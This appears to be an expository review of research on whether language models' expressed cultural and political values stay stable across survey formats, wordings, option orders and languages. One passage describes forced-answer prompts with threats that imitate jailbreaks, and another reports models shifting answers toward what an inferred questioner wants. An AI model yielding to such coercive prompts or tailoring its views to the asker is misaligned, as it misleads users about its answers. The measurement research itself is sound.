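# Stability of language models' expressed cultural values across question formats and wordings

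## How researchers ask a language model about its values

A language model is a program that has been trained on very large amounts of text and writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. For several years, researchers have tried to find out which cultural and moral values these models express. They usually take a questionnaire that social scientists wrote for people, put its questions to the model, and compare the answers with those of people in different countries. *Elicited values* are the values a model appears to have, judging by its answers or choices in a test.

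Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* and found that five OpenAI models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Those models are old now, but researchers still use the method. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models.

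One practical reason to survey a language model about its values is that some people think an AI system should follow the values or norms of a particular community rather than one set meant for everybody. Anyone who adopts this goal, a *community-relative target*, needs a way to check whether a system meets it, and survey answers are an obvious candidate. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a model's alignment with a culture as the degree to which its behaviour reflects what people in that culture commonly believe to be desirable and proper.

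A model's answers can change when researchers reorder the options, reword the question or ask for a sentence instead of a number. A *cultural stance* is a steady tendency to favour one side of a question on which cultures differ. If a model's answer depends on the form of the question, it is unclear in what sense the model has a cultural stance that could be compared with a community's.

### The questionnaires

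Four instruments appear often in this research. The largest is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has collected data in more than 120 countries over forty years and began its eighth wave in January 2024. Most studies of language models use the seventh wave, for which interviewers questioned 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, by the count in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). A sister project, the European Values Study, includes many of the same questions, and researchers often merge data from the two under the name Integrated Values Surveys.

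*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions for testing models, along with the answers people gave in each country. Of these questions, 353 come from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international polls.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, scored national cultures on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism against collectivism, masculinity against femininity, avoidance of uncertainty, long-term against short-term orientation, and indulgence against restraint. His Values Survey Module has 24 questions, and fixed formulas turn the answers into the six scores. Researchers often adapt the questions before giving them to a model. Khan and colleagues, for example,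 changed them from the second person to the third.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of what individuals care about names ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures these values indirectly. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and rate how much each person is like them.

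### One question, from the interview to the score

In one WVS item, the interviewer reads out a list of things, including homosexuality, and asks whether each can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between. The respondent answers from a card on which 1 means "never justifiable" and 10 means "always justifiable" (Our World in Data, *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified*, 2025).

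People disagree about this a great deal, within countries as well as between them. In the American data of 2017, which IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) breaks down option by option, 34.8% of respondents chose 10 and 17.1% chose 1. The mean of the valid answers comes to about 6.5. In Jordan, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), 89.5% chose 1, which puts the mean near 1.3. Andorra's mean, from the counts that IHSN gives, is about 8.0. (These are means of raw counts. A proper national estimate weights respondents so that the sample resembles the population.)

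Tao and colleagues wrote a two-part prompt for the model. The first part gave it a role: "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The second part contained the question "How justifiable do you think homosexuality is?", an explanation of the ten-point scale in words, and an instruction to reply with only a number and no reasons.

This prompt differs from the question the Jordanians and Americans heard. It omits the list of other actions and requires a score, whereas 44 of the 2,596 Americans gave no answer or said they didn't know. Researchers call this format a *forced choice* because the model must pick a listed option and cannot give a neutral or free answer. Taken literally, the opening instruction asks for a guess about the average human being, and a good guess would fall somewhere among the national means. Yet researchers usually treat the reply as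 the model's own default position.

Other adaptations change the survey questions more. In experiments on Google's 2022 models for the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) asked whether homosexuality "is justifiable or not justifiable" and listed four worded answers instead of ten numbers. Those models could not spread their probabilities sensibly over ten options, and Johnson eventually collapsed the ten-point scales into a positive and a negative side.

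A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can therefore look for the model's answer either in these probabilities or in the text it writes.

Researchers can directly read the probability the model gives each listed option after the question, then rescale these probabilities to add up to one. This produces a distribution, perhaps 60% on one option and 40% on another, which they can compare with the percentages of people who chose each. Durmus and colleagues used this method. Johnson did too, averaging over six to twenty rewordings of each question and then dividing out the model's general tendency to favour certain answer words, such as "very important", before it had seen any question.

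Researchers can also let the model write a reply and take the answer from its text. This is closer to what a chatbot user sees, and it is the practical choice for many commercial models, whose makers release only some of the probabilities. The researchers then have to parse the replies. Tao and colleagues adjusted their instructions until the models reliably returned a bare answer, checked every response by hand, extracted the score from any reply that put it in a sentence, and recorded refusals as missing. Refusals were rare. When GPT-3.5-turbo answered on behalf of named countries, it refused the homosexuality item in 2 of 1,070 cases and a similar item on abortion in 30. Some researchers instead omit the list of options, so that the model gives a *free-text answer* in its own words, which a person or a program then classifies.

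A model's most probable first token and its written answer can disagree. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two and found that the first token heavily misrepresented the written answer, especially when the model was likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when researchers altered the question.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of extracting an answer from ten models. The researchers presented each question with and without option labels, in original and reversed order, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 when software restricted the model to valid options, and 0.76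 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. Models of up to 3 billion parameters did badly with every method. The task was to predict the political answers of particular Americans and Germans, so the experiment doesn't bear directly on a model's own values. Still, it suggests that some of the instability in older studies came from how researchers extracted answers, and some from the small size of the models.

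Suppose a researcher is comparing a model with a country, and the model answers 10 on the homosexuality item. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) report in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* that four of the twelve models they tested, including GPT-4o, gave this answer every time.

The simplest comparison measures how far the model's answer is from each national mean, for example 2.0 points for Andorra, 3.5 for the United States and 8.7 for Jordan. To combine questions with different scales, researchers rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1 and average the squared differences. Tao and colleagues instead turned the answers to ten items into a position on a two-dimensional map of world cultures. Whatever the method, human and model answers must be scored the same way. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) weights the human answers properly and then scores both sets identically.

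Comparing only means can mislead. Only about 8% of the Americans chose 6 or 7, the two numbers on either side of their average, so a model that answered 6 every time would nearly match their mean but have a very different distribution. For this reason Durmus and colleagues compared whole distributions. For each question they computed the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, subtracted it from one to get a similarity, and averaged the similarities over all the questions. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model put 1.35% of its probability on the economy, which 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians had chosen, so it was closer to the Americans but far from both.

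### Why the answer can change

When a researcher asks again and gets a different answer, the cause may be chance. A model doesn't have to write its most probable token. Usually it draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of writing that token is

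$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A model that leans 60 to 40 between two options picks the less likely one four times in ten at a temperature of $T=1$, and about three times in ten at $T=0.5$. At $T=0$, by convention, it always picks the more likely one, which is called *greedy* decoding. Tao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to get the most consistent answers. This removes most of the noise, but it also makes a 60–40 lean look like a firm preference.

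The choice between repeated sampling and greedy decoding can change the conclusion. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models and measured the average squared difference between their answers and national means on a 0-to-1 scale. Between pairs of the six countries in the study, this difference ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). With repeated sampling, one Mistral model that was told to reason before answering differed from the United States by 0.022, about as much as two Western countries differ from each other. With greedy decoding, the same model differed by 0.188, more than Germany differs from Iran. The gap between the two methods may be narrower in larger models. But Libovický also found that a stable estimate takes around a hundred samples,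 and most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

The form of the question can also change the answer. A *meaning-preserving change* should not alter the question's meaning, such as listing the options in reverse. The most common kind is a *paraphrase*, a rewording that keeps the meaning. Tao and colleagues used ten versions of their opening instruction, with "typical person" or "individual" in place of "average human being", and averaged the results. Averaging gives a more stable result but hides how much the answers vary between versions.

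Nguyen and Ahmad tried thirty versions, some warm in tone and some combative. On the homosexuality item, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer differed from its reference answer in 25 of the 29 other versions. Most of these changes were probably small, since the standard deviation of its answers was 1.23 points on the ten-point scale. Counting how often an answer changes can therefore give quite a different impression of a model than measuring how far it moves.

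Deciding whether a change preserves meaning takes judgement and is sometimes difficult. One of Tao and colleagues' ten versions uses the phrase "world citizen". Someone described this way may well hold more cosmopolitan views than the average person, so a model that shifted its answer accordingly would have followed the instruction correctly.

Some changes to a question should change the answer. If a researcher asks how a Jordanian would answer and then how an Andorran would, the replies should differ, and a model that said 10 both times would be consistent but wrong about Jordan. Changes in the situation should matter too, because a question about lying to a murderer is not a paraphrase of one about lying to a customer. But a large shift isn't necessarily accurate. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it gave "morally unacceptable"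 a probability of 0.8%. The figure rose to 73.9% when they asked how someone from Russia would answer, though about 31% of actual Russians gave that answer.

So a shift in a model's answers is evidence against its holding a cultural stance only if the change to the prompt should not have affected the answers and the shift is larger than chance would produce.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists call a measurement *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures what it claims to measure. A kitchen scale that shows the same weight each time a melon is put on it is reliable, but the weight is not a valid measure of whether the melon is ripe. A scale that showed a different number each time would be no use for measuring either weight or ripeness. Nguyen and Ahmad make the same point about surveys of models, which must be reliable to be valid but can be reliable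 without being valid.

The four models that always answered 10 are reliable on that item, but their consistency doesn't show what the 10 measures. It could express a stance in favour of accepting homosexuality, which would also show up in other tasks. It could be a poor guess about the average person. Or it could be a response bias, in this case a habit of choosing the top of a scale whatever the question.

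People's answers to values surveys correlate with how they behave, which gives researchers some outside evidence for interpreting those answers. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that the same holds for models, and Libovický points out that a model may endorse a value when asked about it directly and still write texts that contradict it. Durmus and colleagues called the validity of their own measure limited because the surveys were not designed for language models. Repeating a question in the same words would not show whether an answer reflects a stance, a bad guess or a habit, so researchers began to vary the form of the question.

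## The Political Compass Test with and without forced answers

Much of the debate about stability goes back to an experiment in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow*. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) repeatedly gave language models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, with stricter or looser rules for answering each time.

The propositions come from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire from 2001. A typical one is "The freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two scores between −10 and +10. The economic score runs from left (negative) to right, and the social score from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian.

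Many of the social propositions concern matters on which cultures differ, such as sex outside marriage and adoption by same-sex couples. The social score may measure cultural attitudes better than attitudes to authority, so a model that scores as "libertarian" may simply be culturally progressive. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models this test and two others. The social scores correlated at 0.72 with cultural progressivism on one of the other tests, but at only 0.03 with that test's measure of authority.

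Röttger and colleagues first reviewed how others had used the test on language models. They found 12 papers, 10 of which used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the four options. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), for example, reported average scores of −3.69 (economic) and −4.19 (social) for 24 models. Its author repeated each question up to ten times until the model gave a valid answer, and picked one at random if it never did. Another team described forcing an answer as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". Only three of the 12 checked robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompts.

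### From asking to insisting

In their first experiment, Röttger and colleagues showed ten models each proposition and the four options without telling them to choose one. They set the temperature to 0 and counted an answer as valid if it picked a single option. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth GPT model, a version of GPT-3.5, gave one. The three Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the propositions. Two versions of Mistral 7B had the highest rates, at 75.8% and 71.0%.

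In 95 of a sample of 100 invalid answers, the model wrote that it could not express an opinion, usually because it was an AI. Most still discussed the proposition, with 63 giving arguments for both sides and 22 arguing for one side. Only 6 were refusals. The test treats all of these quite different responses as missing data. Someone who sees a good case both for and against spanking children has a position on it, and a model that argues for one side while denying that it has opinions has arguably taken that side.

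The next experiment used four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label." The second added that the model had to pick one of the four options, the third added "or I will lose my job", and the last added that the user's grandmother would die. The threats imitate jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Neither GPT-4 model gave more than a few valid answers under any of the four instructions, while the GPT-3.5 models gave at least 80.6% valid answers. Llama 2 complied with the plain instructions but stopped complying when the threats appeared. The older Mistral model answered every question under all four. Which models receive a score therefore depends on the instruction used.

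### Ten ways of asking for an opinion

The paraphrase experiment used only the two models that had complied best, the older Mistral 7B and the newer GPT-3.5. Every prompt included the lost-job instruction, and only the opening question varied. Its ten versions asked for the model's "opinion", "view", "thoughts" and so on.

Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis when asked for its "perspective", and −6.0 and −3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the propositions. GPT-3.5 went from −1.5 and −1.9 with "perceive" to −3.2 and −4.4 with "state your opinion". Each change in wording moved the model about three points, which according to the paper is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's website in 2020. This comparison makes the shifts sound larger than they are, since the website must have placed the two men less than three points apart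 on a map 20 points wide.

Answers to individual propositions also changed with the wording. Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

Yet Mistral and GPT-3.5 both stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. The wording changed how far from the centre they landed and which side they took on a minority of propositions. Mistral never switched sides on 48 propositions, and GPT-3.5 never did on 39.

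A model that always gave the same answer could stay in one quadrant regardless of the propositions' content. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the test's scoring and found that always picking the first option puts a model 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. The economic score stays at about zero, because agreement counts as left-wing on half of the economic propositions and right-wing on the other half. Random guessing gives an average of zero on both axes, and their figures imply a standard deviation of about 2 points for the economic score and 1.2 for the social one. Mistral's economic scores of −3.6 and −6.0 are hard to explain by either constant answers or guessing. GPT-3.5's placement at −1.5 and −1.9 is much weaker evidence against guessing on its own, although ten guessed placements would be very unlikely to share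 a quadrant.

The contradictions may also be less serious than they look. At a temperature of 0, a trivial change of wording can flip the answer of a model that favors one side of a proposition by only 51 to 49. Debevc and colleagues saw this trade-off in newer models, whose answers became less random but more sensitive to wording at lower temperatures. A model that flips for this reason has hardly any stance on the proposition, rather than two opposite ones.

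### Free text

In the last experiment, the same two models wrote free-text answers for ten imagined situations, such as a podcast, a town hall meeting or a personal blog. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched the human ones almost perfectly on a sample of 200.

On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23 propositions, and neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition.

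A shift that only goes from agreement to disagreement looks more like a response bias than a change of politics. In the hand-labelled sample, 79% of the free-text answers disagreed with the proposition. This bias may also help explain the finding that both models became more libertarian in free text. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded the propositions by hand and found 25 on the social axis where agreement counts towards the right and only 10 where it counts towards the left. A drift towards disagreeing would therefore make a model look more libertarian whatever it was responding to.

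Writing freely did not remove the contradictions. Mistral still took both sides on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13. The free-text prompts also demanded a "clear stance", so this experiment compared two kinds of pressure to take a side, and it tells us little about what the models would have written with no pressure. (Other researchers have since compared the two formats on cultural surveys.)

### Whether a forced answer reveals anything

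Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers can't draw conclusions about a model from the side it takes under pressure if it would not normally take one. This is a good argument if the aim is to predict what users will see. Developers may train chat models to decline, by default, to take sides on controversial questions. A researcher who discards this response and scores an answer extracted by threats is measuring something that most users will never encounter.

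One argument for forcing an answer is that it can expose a leaning that the default response hides, and that this leaning could matter whenever an application demands a one-word verdict. If forced answers revealed nothing, they should look like guesses or formatting habits. Debevc and colleagues tested this on eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. Instead of letting the models write replies, they read off the probabilities of the four answer labels and ignored every other possible reply, so no model could avoid answering. They sampled 300 combinations of language, wording and format for each model, and averaged over reversed orders and reversed labels so that a preference for a position or a letter would cancel out.

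They then counted how often the most probable answer pointed in the left-libertarian direction, where a model that ignored the propositions would score 0.50. The smallest Gemma model scored exactly 0.50. The largest scored 0.71 on economic propositions and 0.70 on social ones, and the largest Qwen model scored 0.67 and 0.69. The larger models seem to have a leaning that depends on the propositions' content, but it is modest, since about three in ten answers point the other way. A score near the centre, like the smallest Gemma model's, can come from guessing as easily as from moderation.

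Forcing answers also has a practical defence. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) covers millions of responses and reports that free text would have made the experiment computationally impractical. This defence doesn't show what the forced format measures.

Even a consistent forced answer may depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave the Political Compass Test and questions from American opinion polls to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no introduction, all six leaned left. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", five of the six moved right of centre on the Political Compass. GPT-5 went from about −1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from −2 to +2. An introduction from a progressive Democrat made much less difference.

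Törnberg and Schimmel think the models assume that a questioner who isn't introduced wants a left-leaning answer. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 highly partisan poll questions, 75% of the time they picked the Democrats' preferred option as the answer the questioner wanted to hear. The Republican introduction is awkwardly worded, though, and a model could take it as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this is almost certainly happening to some extent. But if they are even partly right about the implied questioner, a test that always uses the same bare prompt will find a steady leaning partly because it always implies the same questioner.

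Refusal rates are also unstable and should be measured separately. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote in real Swiss referendums and counted ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies as refusals. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when given a brief summary in German, 54% when given the summary in Romansh, and 13% when given the full German text with the arguments for and against. Barmettler left Gemini out of the main comparison because there was almost nothing to compare. Averages over "language models" often cover only the models that comply. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by using indirect writing tasks, which produce fewer refusals than direct questions, according to *POW* (2025).

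### What newer models do

The ten models in the 2024 experiment are long out of date, and Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that later models would be more stable. Sakhawat and colleagues tested this fairly directly by using ten openings derived from the 2024 paraphrases with seven newer models. The model accounted for 96.9% of the variation in economic scores and 94.8% in social scores, and the wording accounted for less than 1% of each.

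Such percentages show whether wording changes a model's score by much compared with the differences between models. They don't show that individual answers stayed the same, since changes on different propositions can cancel out in the total. They also depend on what the researchers vary. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) describes a design with fixed wording and varied personas (the characters the model is told to play), in which most of the variation did not come from the model. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, however, report in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that wording significantly influences the scores, while settings such as temperature barely affect them.

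The most informative recent test varied the language as well as the wording. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, using the official version in each language. The models had to reply with a single digit, and the authors ran the whole test four times at a temperature of 0.5. Of 3,712 completed calls, only one failed to produce a usable number, a striking contrast with GPT-4 in 2024. (The authors capped replies at five tokens, which left little room for declining.)

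Fourteen of the 15 combinations of model and language landed in the left-libertarian quadrant. The exception was GPT-3.5 in French, with a social score of +0.3 compared with −3.9 in English. Scores also varied a good deal within the quadrant. Switching from English to another language reversed four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models, although some of those pairs were nearly tied.

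To find out how much of this came from wording, Levy Yeyati and colleagues paraphrased each questionnaire by machine-translating it into German and back. This changed 53 of the 62 English propositions, and similar numbers in Spanish and French. The answers to individual propositions remained very similar, with a correlation between the official and paraphrased versions of 0.79 to 0.97 for each model and language. The three correlations below 0.89 were all for GPT-3.5. But some differences between languages vanished and others appeared. The table gives each model's economic score in Spanish minus its score in English, as they report it for the two versions.

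| Model | Official wording | Paraphrased wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | −0.03 | −2.16 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −1.91 | −1.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | −1.03 | −0.94 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | −1.47 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.56 | +0.16 |

GPT-3.5 looks more right-wing in Spanish than in English with the official wording, but not with the paraphrased wording. Three other models show no real difference between the languages with the official wording but look more left-wing in Spanish with the paraphrased wording.

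The English questionnaire probably accounts for most of this difference. Paraphrasing it moved the economic scores of four models to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, which makes their Spanish scores look further left by comparison. Machine translation may have changed the meaning of a few English propositions. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so they don't attribute the differences to wording alone.

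Answers can correlate at over 0.9 while a score moves by two points. A high correlation means that the propositions that drew the most agreement before still do, but many answers may have shifted slightly in one direction. The economic score also rests on only 18 propositions, and by Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction, going from one extreme answer to the other on a single proposition moves it by 1.1 points on average. The largest of these shifts could come from two or three complete reversals, or from a single step in the same direction on about seven propositions.

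Some differences between languages remained. In French, GPT-3.5 still scored 2.6 points to the right of its English position on the economic axis, compared with 4.8 under the official wording. Independent translations of the questionnaire also reproduced 12 of the 13 clearest differences. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that some models' scores barely vary between paraphrases in the same language but differ substantially between languages.

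### Local and global claims

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in situations that resemble real use, checking that the results are robust, and making *local* rather than *global* claims. "GPT-3.5 is left-libertarian" is a global claim. A local version would be that the 1106 version of GPT-3.5, when told in English to pick one of four options, falls in the left-libertarian quadrant under ten wordings of the question. Their data support the local claim but not the global one, partly because the same model almost never picked an option unless the prompt forced it to.

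Barmettler's Swiss experiment shows how misleading a general claim about models' politics can be. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, the models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. When eight of them voted on 48 real referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Part of the difference may come from the switch from a four-point scale to yes or no. Part of it seems to come from caution, since Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, regardless of their political direction. Voting on a specific bill also differs from answering a general policy question, so a model can respond differently to the two without being inconsistent. Still, predicting the votes from the Smartvote results would have got the models' closest party wrong in most cases.

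Röttger and colleagues advise keeping claims specific to the prompts tested, but accept that consistent results from a large and varied set of tests may justify broader claims. Results from dozens of models and several languages now provide this kind of support for the finding that models lean left-libertarian on forced questionnaires. Finer comparisons between models lack such support. In English, for example, Levy Yeyati and colleagues' economic scores put GPT-5.2 0.03 points to the left of GPT-4o, a tiny fraction of the shift that rewording the questionnaire can cause.

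## Changing the order, labels and number of answer options

Reordering the answer options is one of the clearest ways to change a question's format without changing its meaning, since "very important" means the same thing at the top of a list as at the bottom. If a model picks a different answer when the order changes, researchers call this an *option-order effect*.

Khan and colleagues tested for this effect with 180 four-point questions from GlobalOpinionQA, all with human answers from the same 15 countries. They put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In one version of "How important is religion in your life?", the options ran from 1 for "very important" to 4 for "not at all important", and in another they ran the opposite way. They also varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text. They set the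 temperature to 0 and ran each prompt three times, so chance should explain little of any difference.

Changing the format significantly shifted the answers of all five models. Many of the shifts exceeded 0.114, which the paper gives as the standard deviation between countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that superficial changes often have larger effects than real cultural differences between people. Whether that is right depends on how they computed the shifts and the standard deviation.

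### Is format a bigger influence than culture?

The standard deviation of national averages, 0.114, is measured on a scale from 0 for the lowest answer to 1 for the highest. Neighbouring answers on a four-point question are 0.333 apart, so 0.114 is about a third of a step. If national averages are normally distributed, two countries picked at random differ by about 0.13 on average, and the highest and lowest of 15 countries differ by about 0.40. A shift of 0.114 is therefore close to the typical gap between two countries, but far smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest.

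For the size of a format effect, the paper gives the formula

$$\text{effect} = |w_1\mu_1 - w_2\mu_2|$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average answers under the two formats, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of all answers that came from each. Since each format supplies half of the answers, both weights are 0.5, and the effect is only half the difference between the averages. An effect of 0.114 would mean that the averages were 0.228 apart. The paper also describes the measure in words as the plain difference between averages, which would not halve anything. Either way the gap is at least as large as the reported effect, so the halving doesn't undermine the conclusion. If anything, it makes the format effects look too small.

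Other features of the comparison call for caution. A country's score averages many people's answers, whereas a model at a temperature of 0 gives one whole-number answer to each question. The model would reach a gap of 0.114 by moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions, for example from "very" to "rather" important. The comparison also works only if the researchers converted answers from the reversed lists back to the original direction, because a model that consistently answered "rather important" would reply 2 to one list and 3 to the other. The paper describes how the answers were rescaled but doesn't mention this conversion.

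A safer reading is that format often moved these models' average answers by about as much as one country typically differs from another. That is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to say which country a model resembles. (Khan and colleagues found similar instability when models rated job applicants' cover letters.)

### Favouring a letter or a place in the list

A model that keeps answering A may favour either the letter or the first position. An ordinary list puts A first, so only a specially designed test can distinguish the two.

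In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly household survey, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. They first shuffled the answers but kept the letters in alphabetical order. On a question with two options, a model with no preference for a letter or position should choose A half the time on average over the orders. All the models departed substantially from this standard, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to give the same letter almost regardless of the question.

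Next, the researchers shuffled the letters as well, so that a list might start with "B. Male" and continue with "A. Female". The older models in this test showed both letter and position biases, but the letter bias was more common and shrank less as model size increased. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour A because it is a common first word in English sentences. They replaced the label B with "I", which is an even more common first word, and the small models switched to favouring I.

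Using letters of roughly equal frequency, such as R, S and N, as neutral labels somewhat reduced the models' preference for particular labels but strengthened their preference for particular positions. The models seem to rely on position when no label stands out.

In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) tested the effect of position alone. They gave Hofstede's questionnaire to six chat models and shuffled the options but kept each option's number attached to its text, so an answer of 4 always meant the same thing. For most models, scores from the original and shuffled versions were highly correlated, but the answers did move. Zhong and colleagues measured this movement on a scale where a value above 1 means that shuffling separated a model's answers more than nationality separates people's. One model scored 1.03, and the others ranged from 0.23 to 0.68. This result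 is milder than what Khan and colleagues found when they made a comparison with culture, although the models were answering as imagined people of given nationalities, ages and genders, and their own default answers might have moved differently.

Reordering the options also changed answers more than adding typing errors to the questions did. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports an average option-order effect of 24.9 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 45.8 for the 13-billion-parameter version. Typing errors had effects of no more than 2.3 and 11.7. Switching between an odd and an even number of options, which adds or removes a midpoint, had little effect on either model (1.1 and 3.5).

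### Answers that average out to nearly random

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the different orders and measured their spread with normalised entropy, which is 1 if every option is equally likely and 0 if one option gets all the probability. *Base models*, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions, scored about 1 regardless of their size or the question. For example, they split evenly on the census question about a person's sex, where Americans also split almost evenly, and on whether the person has given birth in the past year, where most Americans answer "no".

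Models with further training gave answers that varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the American population's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but it was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This matters for cultural comparisons because a model that answers at random will look most like whichever population is most evenly divided. If one country splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 90 to 10, the model will appear far better aligned with the first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too, including GlobalOpinionQA. It could explain part of an earlier finding that the Americans base models best represented were moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. Those groups' answers were closer to an even split than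 the answers of other ideological, income and religious groups.

The census results reflect the strength of these habits more than they reflect values, because a prompt that asks for "this person's sex" without describing the person has no better answer than an even split. The replication on opinion questions is more informative about values, though it relied on first-token probabilities. The models are also old. The larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested kept a modest leaning after similar averaging, so "near-random" is no longer a good general description of models' answers.

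### Factual and value questions under seven changes

If models also change their answers to factual questions when the order of the options changes, some of the instability on value questions is a general weakness at multiple choice. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of question in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*. They took factual questions from two tests of general and scientific knowledge and one of knowledge about cultures, and value questions from the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and the ValueBench collection. Models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered each question at a temperature of 0 under seven kinds of change.

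The researchers defined consistency as the share of a question's versions in which a model gave its most frequent answer. A model that chose "agree" in three of four versions would have a consistency of 0.75. The averages were as follows.

| What changed | Factual questions | Value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing and capitals | 0.873 | 0.743 |
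| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Changing the option order gave a very different result from all the other changes. But the score of 0.328 for value questions is hard to interpret, because the paper leaves unclear whether the researchers matched each chosen letter to the text of its option. If they did, the low score means that the models were following positions or labels instead of content. If they didn't, it could mean that the models were following content, since a model that always picked "agree" would have to name a different letter every time "agree" moved.

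A model that guessed among four options in four versions of a question would score 0.53 on average, because some of its answers would match by chance. The score of 0.33 is lower, which suggests something systematic. The model could have a strong tendency to choose a particular position, or its answers could have been consistent but not scored as such. The description of the factual questions is clearer, because the researchers say they tracked the correct answer when they shuffled the options.

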